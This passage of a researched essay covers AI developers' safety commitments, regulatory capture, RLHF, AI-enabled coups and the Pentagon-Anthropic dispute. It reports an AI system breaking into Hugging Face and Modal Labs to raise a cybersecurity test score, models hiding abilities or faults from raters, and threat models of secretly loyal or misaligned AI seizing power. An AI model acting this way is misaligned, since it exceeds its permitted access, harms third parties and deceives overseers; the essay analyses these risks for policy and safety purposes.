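He correctly predicted the reasons as well as the direction. Anthropic justified version 3.0 by saying that if responsible developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. His forecast was fairly safe, though, because companies rarely give up their market position for years unless forced to. The hardest test will come when a company is about to build the kind of AI he had in mind.

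The last row has changed most. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development deliberately. They wrote that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Greenblatt gives much the same explanation, but the employees offered it as a reason for governments to act.

### OpenAI's two commitments

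OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team was much simpler than the RSP. In July 2023 the company pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over the next four years on the problem of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. In May 2024 Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, reported that the team had never received anything close to that share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month, after both of its leaders had left.

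OpenAI promised 20% of its 2023 computing power, a fixed amount, so the burden would have shrunk as the company grew. If its computing power tripled every year, that amount would be only about 0.7% of the total three years later. By Fortune's account, OpenAI still didn't deliver. Karnofsky's grey zone can't explain this failure, because keeping the promise didn't require anyone to judge whether a model was dangerous. A simpler explanation is that other teams wanted the same chips, and no outsider could see who was getting them.

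In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that resembles the escape clause in Anthropic's version 2. It allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition sets a low minimum if the other developer has almost no safeguards.

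OpenAI has also paused work without having promised to do so. In July 2026 an AI system broke into the AI companies Hugging Face and Modal Labs while trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own model training. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". A real incident seems to have influenced the company more than written rules had, at least for a while, but this kind of response is little help with dangers whose first incident could be a catastrophe.

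### Anthropic's steps in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Five days earlier, METR had published its own estimate of a sharp speed-up at the company.

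The threshold, a doubling of the rate of AI progress, is close to the one that version 2 called AI R&D-5. Karnofsky had written that under the old policy, declaring a model over that line would have required a pause or slowdown. The new policy requires Anthropic to produce Risk Reports with outside review and make progress on its Roadmap. Anthropic's declaration fits his prediction that a company will be more honest about risk when honesty has milder consequences for it. But Anthropic's models had also improved a great deal since February, and METR was watching, so the policy change may not be the reason for the declaration.

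It could trigger one of the remaining promises to delay. Anthropic says it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, if it has built or is about to build a model at this level and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, Anthropic will seldom have the evidence that would oblige it to wait.

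Anthropic did delay training a model, but voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities. Anthropic had already made some temporary changes to its own pace. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said that the company wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

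One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was safetywashing. Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and needed the time and computers for later stages of their training. Others answered that an employee would probably expose a fake pause, and that the company was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety. The announcement came shortly before a share sale and less than two weeks after the Center for AI Safety's statement, so Anthropic had reasons to want good publicity. Outsiders can't tell how far the delay set Anthropic back without seeing its training schedule. It probably did to some extent, since Amodei describes six weeks as "very substantial" in such a close race.

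The effect on dangerous capabilities looks much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay will postpone them by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the six weeks, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the training run can use whatever the researchers have learned by the time it starts in January.

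Anthropic also announced an experiment in which it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. This wait is a third as long as the delay to pretraining, but it would apply to every new frontier model and slow the process by which each model helps build the next. Lifland expects that continuing the policy throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

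In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that the 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days, and the 60-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would postpone it by 126 days. They explain that researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They used the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so their result doesn't independently confirm Lifland's. If that model is wrong about how much AI research depends on having the newest system, both estimates will be wrong in the same direction.

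In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) recalls comparing Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he thought he should have said 85 instead of 50.

He has a point if the delay is measured only in days of postponement. But Amodei's stated purpose was to gain time for work on security and alignment, and the estimate of two to three days doesn't measure what that work achieves. The delay could be worth far more than the estimate suggests if Anthropic used the six weeks to close a serious weakness in the protection of its model weights, but very little if staff carried on much as before. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar point to Fortune (2026) about the company's earlier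 changes of pace. He called them a good first step, but said that companies needed to use the extra time for serious preventative controls, which "still seem to be missing". He also wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify.

The delay partly meets the test that Mowshowitz set in the spring. Anthropic did hold back at some cost to itself, which is more than a strict reading of Greenblatt's forecast would predict. But six weeks is hardly an extended pause, and the company chose when it began and decides when it ends. The old RSP at least named a condition that Anthropic had to meet before continuing. For the November delay, Amodei described a higher standard of alignment and security but gave outsiders no way to check in January whether the company had met it.

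## How regulated companies shape the rules that bind them

Anthropic's delay in November lacked an outside check on whether the company had met its conditions for carrying on. A law could provide one, but companies lobby over the wording of laws, explain their technology to the officials who will enforce them and sometimes draft the bills. Whenever a company supports a law, it is easy to accuse it of regulatory capture (bending the rules towards its own interests and away from the public's) but much harder to show that this has happened.

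### Small groups with a lot at stake

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture", but people have associated it with him ever since.

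One of his examples was the US quota on imported oil, which cost the country at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. He thought $2.5 billion in cash would have been just as attractive to the oil industry. Refiners preferred the quota because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refinery.

The United States had about 200 million people, so the quota cost each of them roughly $25 a year. If a hundred refiners had shared the $2.5 billion equally, each would have gained $25 million, a million times as much. It therefore made sense for a refiner to pay lobbyists to defend the quota. A citizen would have spent more than $25 worth of time just learning how it worked, and almost all the benefit of campaigning against it would have gone to other people. Stigler took this point about organising from the economist Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021).

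Elections don't easily correct the imbalance, because people vote for representatives, not on individual policies such as oil imports. Stigler imagined a politician who refused favours to ten large industries. All ten would work to elect somebody else, and the politician couldn't stay in office on the support of people who only mildly disliked oil quotas, airport subsidies and unnecessary navy shipyards.

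Stigler's evidence was weaker than his argument. In the early 1930s, US states set stricter weight limits for trucks where railways carried freight over short distances and so competed with trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more. Railway distances, farm trucks and road quality together explained about half of the variation in weight limits between states for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Stigler also tried to predict when states would start licensing barbers, dentists and other occupations, but he admitted that the results were weak.

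Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's milder view that a rule can make people safer and still favour large companies. For example, proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and an established drug company can afford this more easily than a small one.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists features of AI that make regulatory capture more likely, including fast innovation, a few companies with most of the resources, and regulators who know less than the companies they regulate. Officials who recognise their ignorance ask experts for help, and many of those experts work for the industry. Other groups also have a lot at stake. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) predicts that AI will threaten the income of lawyers, doctors, universities and media companies, which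 could also press a regulator to protect them.

### Olney's letter

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to regulate the railways. Five years later Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created it. In a letter quoted in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), Olney wrote that the courts had left the commission with almost no real power, but that it satisfied the public's demand for supervision. He expected it to adopt the railways' point of view as it grew older and to become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people".

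Scholars dispute how much the letter proves. The political scientists Samuel Huntington and Marver Bernstein relied on it in their early work on capture, and people still cite it as evidence that the railways controlled the commission from the start. Carpenter and Moss object that it records only what one interested lawyer predicted. Historians have to look at what the commission did to find out whether he was right.

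By 1971 so many economists had criticised the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring the railways that Stigler called the complaint a cliché. Even if they were right, they would still have needed to show that the railways caused this favouritism. Stigler thought blaming the commission was as pointless as blaming a grocer for selling groceries. He believed that commissioners served whoever supported them politically, and that only changing that support would produce a different commission.

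### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss think people diagnose regulatory capture far too readily. They want anyone who alleges it to say what the public interest requires, specifically enough that the claim could be shown wrong. The accuser then has to show that policy shifted away from the public interest and towards what the industry wanted. Finally, they want evidence that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

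By this standard, a company hasn't captured a rule just because it agrees with the rule or gains from it. Almost every regulation helps some firms more than others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. The economist Kip Viscusi noticed in 1992 that large companies stopped asking for changes to a workplace limit on cotton dust once they had complied with it. He presumed that they now valued the limit as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss answer that the rule could have survived because US policy is hard to change, or because the public liked it. They also don't accept motive as proof of capture. If a man is murdered a few days after quarrelling with his son, the police should investigate the son, but the quarrel isn't enough to convict him.

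This standard is demanding, and those who proposed it accept that it will miss some real cases. The closest they can find to a proven case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which by Stigler's account had not let in a single new major airline since 1938. Even there, they say, the evidence that the airlines caused this remains elusive.

They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Suppose a law would be worth 100 points to the public without industry influence. If lobbying reduces that to 40, the capture is weak, and the public is still better off with the law than without it. If lobbying reduces it to −20, the capture is strong, and the public would be better off if the government repealed or replaced the law. Repealing the law because of weak capture would therefore deprive the public of those 40 points.

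Stigler worried about industries that acquired rules to keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss think that in recent decades companies have more often worked to weaken rules or their enforcement, which they call corrosive capture. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for instance, two US banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws didn't apply to the banks they supervised.

### How AI companies influence policy

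Corrosive capture was also the main worry of the experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and asked which routes of influence mattered most in AI policy.

| Route | How it works | Interviews that raised it, of 17 |
|---|---|---|
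| Agenda-setting | Steering debate towards some problems and solutions and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding, jobs and access to computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding unfavourable facts and publicising favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Relying on officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
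| Media capture | Influencing policymakers through the press | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Supporting friendly politicians with money or with invitations to speak | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying the bodies that write technical standards | 1 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

Agenda-setting can be subtle. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details, where they know more than anyone else, much as the military would win an argument about its own statistics. Other experts described companies telling officials that regulation would mean losing an "arms race" with China. One expert thought that companies' voluntary commitments, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect set the agenda for regulation, and California did later build a law around such policies. But Wei and colleagues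 accept that self-regulation is often beneficial.

Industry employed 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023, and 77% of the AI meetings that senior European Commission members registered that year were with AI companies or their allies. Wei and colleagues also report that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private.

The counts show in how many interviews experts raised a route as important, not how well the route works. The interviewers showed the experts a list of routes, which may have prompted some answers. None of the experts worked for a company developing general-purpose AI at the time. No rules of this kind were in force yet, so the experts had little to say about enforcement.

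Most of them did not think that companies had captured US AI policy. They named 14 different goals for regulation in the public interest, so they couldn't easily have agreed on what capture would look like. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, are more alarmed and describe the companies' influence over the rule of law as a growing threat.

Only three of the experts discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One said that legal barriers hardly mattered when a training run already cost a billion dollars. Another suggested that a large company might want to turn its existing practices into law, so that it would have little extra to spend while its rivals had to catch up.

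### SB 53 and GPT-5.3-Codex

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI companies to follow the safety frameworks they write and forbids them to mislead the public about whether they have complied. The frameworks must cover catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

A dispute over the law began within weeks. In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and its chief executive said it was the first to reach the company's "high" risk category for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for such models, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

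*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had complied with the law. The company called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. It believed the model lacked this ability, though it had no definitive test for it and relied on substitutes and its staff's judgement.

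Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on tests of independent work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. The Midas Project's founder found the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law lets a company choose and change its own plan, and only requires the company to follow the plan and not lie about it.

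Many companies' frameworks contain vague wording, which has legal consequences under SB 53. If a company can decide what an unclear promise means after its model is ready, it benefits from writing unclear promises. American courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and a similar rule for safety frameworks would remove much of that benefit. Stigler's theory also works best on questions of wording like this, because hardly any of the many voters who worry about AI will study whether a safeguard depends on one condition or two.

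The dispute doesn't prove capture. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, and legislators may have let companies write their own frameworks because nobody in government knew enough to write better ones. Carpenter and Moss would want evidence that companies sought this arrangement to weaken the law.

In February the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. It acted more openly after OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, a formal investigation of that incident began in September. The office served a subpoena around the end of that month. The California Department of Justice announced it in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), along with wider monitoring of the industry's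 compliance with state law.

California sued OpenAI in mid-November. The suit alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) also reports a claim that OpenAI was deceptive about safety. The department presents the suit as a response to cybersecurity incidents, and the state could win on those grounds without a court deciding what OpenAI's framework required in February.

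Still, a state that sues one of its best-known companies isn't behaving as Olney predicted. California's attorney general is an elected official who deals with every industry, and so depends less on AI companies than a specialised AI agency might. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports that the office is also hiring its own AI experts, which should reduce its reliance on what companies choose to tell it.

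### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. The law already requires companies to report serious incidents. OpenAI wanted it to also require companies to monitor new models for such incidents during training and testing, and to have better cybersecurity throughout development.

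In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems. Kimura said the new duties could create a "moat" around established companies, because smaller developers would struggle to pay for the required staff, technology and committees. He also said more capable models might need this protection, and that both things could be true.

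OpenAI's own words support the reading that it favored regulation as a moat against smaller rivals. In a 2025 letter to the governor, it warned that large firms could absorb the costs of compliance and that "early-stage teams often cannot". Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, and 4% for one that takes in $500 million. OpenAI was also already paying for stronger safeguards, which it complained had caused great cost and delay, and a law would make its rivals pay too. It had also just lost control of its models, which gave it an obvious reason to look responsible.

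But the duty to publish a framework applies only to companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue. If the new rules kept that limit, they would burden Google and Anthropic but not small startups. Kimura's argument depends partly on the rules spreading to more companies later. The break-in also gave OpenAI new information about how dangerous a model can be before release, which is a good reason to change its mind.

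Economists call an alliance between moral and selfish supporters of a rule "bootleggers and Baptists", because both groups gain when a state bans Sunday sales of alcohol. A single company can contain both kinds of supporter, since its safety staff may want a rule for the protection it offers and its lobbyists may want it for the advantage it gives the company. The company may therefore have no single motive for supporting the rule.

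### Amodei, Sacks and the accusation of capture

After Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his "AI czar", told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, since they were the frontier. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, quotes this answer and reports that the Speaker of the House also held companies responsible for safety. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said that worry about AI was "becoming a panic". Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he wanted product liability to discipline AI companies and opposed a system of government approval.

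In an October post, Sacks criticised a draft AI safety bill that he called "Anthropic-written". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces part of the post. The draft would treat any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations as a frontier model. Sacks thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but he also thought the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage startups.

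On 30 November Amodei published a fuller plan for legislation. It included compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, government evaluators inside companies, and a power to block dangerous training. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already adopted some of these measures voluntarily, but that the plan met a "chilly reception" elsewhere. According to Axios, Sacks called it "regulatory capture".

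Some supporters of regulation have a similar worry. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

To meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, Sacks would have to show that policy has shifted towards Anthropic's interests. He can't yet, because Congress hasn't passed the plan. He may turn out to be right about what the law would do, but so far he has made a prediction, as Olney did.

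The two men also disagree about what the public interest requires. Sacks's preference for liability makes sense if AI companies can pay for the harm they cause and courts can trace it to them. Amodei's plan is meant to prevent a catastrophe that kills millions, after which a lawsuit would be of little use. Someone who thinks such a catastrophe very unlikely could reasonably see most of the plan as a burden with no benefit.

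Anthropic has certainly acted to influence the law, but its intent is less clear. The draft's fixed threshold fits Stigler's theory, since more companies will cross it as computing gets cheaper. If prices halved every two years, a training run that costs $40 million today would cost $10 million in four years. But better training methods also let developers build more capable models with the same amount of computing, so safety might require a fixed threshold. The compulsory wait also fits both explanations. It would slow Anthropic down, but its rivals would have to wait too, so Anthropic could keep its position in the market.

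The same standard of proof applies to people who oppose regulation. The LessWrong post *Reverse regulatory capture* describes industries that complain of capture to defeat a rule. If companies had persuaded the government to leave AI unregulated against the public interest, that would be corrosive capture, but Sacks's dislike of the plan isn't evidence that they did.

### Telling capture from sincere support

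The most direct evidence of capture would be internal documents showing that a company valued a rule because it would stop competitors. Successive drafts of a bill could also help if they showed that the company asked for exceptions covering its own weak points and legislators agreed without giving a public reason. Once a law passed, investigators could check whether officials repeatedly interpreted unclear wording in the company's favour after meeting with it privately. A single favourable ruling would be weak evidence, because the company will sometimes be right.

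A company that supports regulation because it cares about the danger should still support it when doing so brings no advantage. It should back duties that go beyond what it already does, including ones that burden it more than its rivals. It should ask for the same things in private as in public, and accept that someone else will decide what its framework means. OpenAI could have shown this by supporting a rule that ambiguous commitments be interpreted in the stricter way. Anthropic's voluntary measures are some evidence of sincerity, because they took time that its rivals did not have to spend. But a company may also adopt a practice early because it expects to shape the law around that practice.

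Carpenter and Moss reserve the word "capture" for industries that knowingly push policy away from the public interest. An honest company that persuaded Congress to adopt a bad rule wouldn't meet that definition, but the rule could do just as much harm. Legislators therefore need to check what a company's draft would do even if they trust its motives, and they don't need to prove bad intent before changing it.

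Congress could test Sacks's objection by raising the computing threshold, or adding a revenue minimum like California's, so that the law covered only true frontier companies but kept every duty on Anthropic. If Anthropic still supported the bill, it would be hard to argue that the company mainly wanted to hold back startups. If it withdrew its support and couldn't point to a danger from the smaller companies, Sacks would have a much stronger case.

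## Safety research and government powers used for other ends

Companies can weaken a safety rule by influencing how legislators write it. Even when a measure isn't weakened, people can carry it out competently for a different purpose, as happened with the HFC-23 credits. In AI, the longest-running argument about this concerns a training method that alignment researchers developed and that helped make chatbots a huge business.

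### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its output. A person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers. If two answers score *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted chance that people will prefer the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)). A one-point lead means a 73% chance, and a two-point lead means 88%. The developers then adjust the original model so that its answers score higher. They usually add a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, because otherwise it tends to produce strange answers that the reward model overrates.

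Alignment researchers wanted reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, though people can often recognise one. In an early demonstration in 2017, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, saw it as a basic step towards harder methods, such as having AI systems debate each other so that people could supervise work they couldn't judge unaided.

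RLHF also made language models much more useful. A model that has only learned to predict text may answer a question with more questions. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of the ordinary GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT came out at the end of that year and had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months later.

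In early 2023 Christiano published an assessment of whether the work had done more harm than good, and concluded that it had been clearly worthwhile. He argued that researchers had to try basic solutions before they could test harder ones, and that trying them taught researchers how to turn theory into working systems. He didn't think RLHF mattered much to companies' profits yet, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He expected that companies would have developed it anyway once it did matter. His "wild guess" was that his own work had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

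Oliver Habryka disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was the main difference between ChatGPT and its predecessors, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and drawn about $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Christiano found this figure absurd until he learned that Habryka was counting total investment of $200 billion to $500 billion, of which $10 billion is 2 to 5%. Christiano then guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. Habryka's bigger worry was that more companies were now in the race, which would make regulation harder.

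That February, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that threatened and insulted some of its users. This seemed to be a natural experiment, because outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained the chatbot without RLHF. Habryka took its behaviour as evidence that a chatbot without RLHF wasn't a viable product. Others replied that Microsoft might just have trained it badly.

Nobody can rerun those years without RLHF, so the dispute is unlikely to be settled. Christiano's best defence is that somebody else would soon have done the work, but that would make his team's work less beneficial as well as less harmful. If RLHF was coming anyway, his team's contribution was to let researchers start earlier on the harder methods. He conceded that most of those methods hadn't worked well on models of GPT-3's size, so researchers would have lost little by waiting. In the formula for a proposal's expected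 effect, any acceleration of AI counts under *S*, the side effects, and proposers of useful safety techniques should expect *S* to be above zero.

### Whose intentions a model follows

RLHF works the same way whatever the raters prefer. OpenAI researchers saw this in 2019, when a programming mistake reversed the sign of the reward during a training run while they were asleep. Raters had been told to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, in fluent English.

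A developer can do the same thing deliberately. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", and a company can comply by telling its raters to prefer answers that do. The more reliably a method makes a model do what its developer intends, the more useful it is to a developer with bad intentions. Solving this part of alignment makes accidents less likely, but it also removes an obstacle for anyone who wanted to misuse AI and couldn't get it to obey.

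This doesn't make such research a mistake, because a model nobody can control is dangerous whoever built it. Developers could also train models to refuse certain orders from anyone, including the developers. Somebody would then have to choose which orders models should refuse, and a model that resists its developer is a problem if its judgement is wrong.

### Coups with AI help

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argued that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a country. Anyone who attempts a coup today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them can refuse or warn others. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove this check.

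As an invented example, if a plot needs 100 people and each has an independent 2% chance of exposing it, there is an 87% chance that somebody will. If it needs only five, the chance is about 10%.

Davidson and colleagues described three ways this could happen. A head of state or company could replace staff with AI systems that were openly loyal to that leader. Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that other people used, perhaps including the systems that build the next generation. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

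Their safeguards include rules against using AI for such purposes and models trained to follow those rules even when a senior person tells them not to. They want outside experts to check models for secret loyalties, and security strong enough that nobody can tamper with a model unnoticed. They also want companies to share powerful capabilities with several parts of government and society, so that no group has them alone.

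If a person used AI to take over a country and was still in charge afterwards, the alignment methods would have worked. Takeover by humans and takeover by AI are still overlapping concerns, although some people treat them as rivals for this reason. Someone who replaces an army with AI has to trust the AI with weapons and has few people left to watch it, so a coup might also make it easier for a misaligned system to take power.

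The main difficulty with the safeguards is that the company leaders and governments they are meant to restrain would have to adopt them. Many leaders might still agree, because each has reason to fear that another will be the first to do what the safeguards are supposed to prevent.

### Problems that leaders can see

Good safety work might also backfire when leaders have no bad intentions. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, which makes them unlikely to release a model until it is solved. A chatbot that helps terrorists build weapons is a legible problem. Once the legible problems are solved, leaders may release a model that still has illegible ones, because they don't know that anything is wrong. Dai's list of neglected problems, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, includes whether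 AI systems will be good at philosophy.

If leaders delay an AI's release only until the legible problems (the ones they can understand) are solved, solving those brings the release forward and leaves less time for the rest. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may have little value or even do harm, much like work that makes AI more capable. Explaining an illegible problem to leaders would then be almost as good as solving it.

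Whether this is right depends heavily on the implementer. Suppose a model has one visible flaw and one hidden flaw. Researchers have a 10% chance each year of fixing the hidden flaw. Fixing the visible one takes five years at the normal pace, or one year with a special effort. If unfixed at release, the hidden flaw has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the visible flaw has a separate 20% chance.

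| | Leaders wait until the visible flaw is solved | Leaders release after one year regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in one year | 45% | 45% |
| Solved in five years | 30% | 56% |

The figures are the chance of a catastrophe. The special effort raises that chance if leaders would have waited and lowers it if they wouldn't have. With these numbers, it does harm overall if the probability that they would have waited is more than about 42%.

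Many of the replies to Dai were about that chance. One commenter pointed out that the Pentagon had announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot called itself "MechaHitler". Others expected competition to push companies into releasing models with obvious faults. Dai answered that the argument could be restated to cover only problems that actually delay a release. The restated argument holds, but it may apply to few problems. The record since then is mixed. OpenAI did pause its training after the Hugging Face break-in, which was a very legible problem.

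Another commenter gave the example of the document that describes how Anthropic's models should behave. Anthropic wouldn't delay a model because this document was mediocre, so improving it makes the model safer without bringing the release forward. The commenter also thought researchers often do their best work on a problem once it is legible, because they can then demonstrate it in experiments. Some problems are only partly legible, and trying to solve one can be a good way to show people that it exists. For instance, researchers who keep breaking the defences of current models give policymakers a reason for caution.

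One of the more sympathetic replies focused less on false confidence than on solutions that make hidden problems worse. Its main example was RLHF, which trains a model on human approval and can teach it to hide faults that raters would mark down. Christiano had answered this concern in 2023 by saying that researchers could still study models trained without RLHF. That helps researchers, but customers and executives mostly see the models trained with it.

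Dai's argument is probably strongest as advice about which problem to work on next. It is a weak reason to leave a known danger unsolved, because that means relying on companies to wait when they have already weakened several of their promises to do so.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments can also use safety powers for other ends. In early 2026 Anthropic's contract terms barred the US military from using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for surveillance of American citizens. The Department of Defense wanted these limits removed, and Anthropic refused.

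On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered it to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He also announced that no military contractor "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The legal summary *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* notes an apparent tension, because Hegseth also said Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months.

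The department made two designations under different laws, and the company had to challenge them in different courts. Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief that a federal court in California provisionally blocked one designation in March. The challenge to the other, which rested on a 2018 act about the security of federal purchasing, went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, that act is rarely used, and the department could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement.

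The government argued that it couldn't depend on a supplier that might interfere with how the military used its product. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the department in court, accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he objects to a "mission-critical" supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. Anthropic said it feared mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones, and that the government was punishing it for saying so. Employees of its main competitors, OpenAI and Google, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

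The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026).

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing tasks the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority held that weighing a new technology's risks was part of Hegseth's job (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

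The difference between the laws may explain part of the conflict. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an adversary, while the 2018 act covers manipulation by any person, so it is easier to apply to an American company in a contract dispute. The courts also differed in how much they trusted the government's account of the danger.

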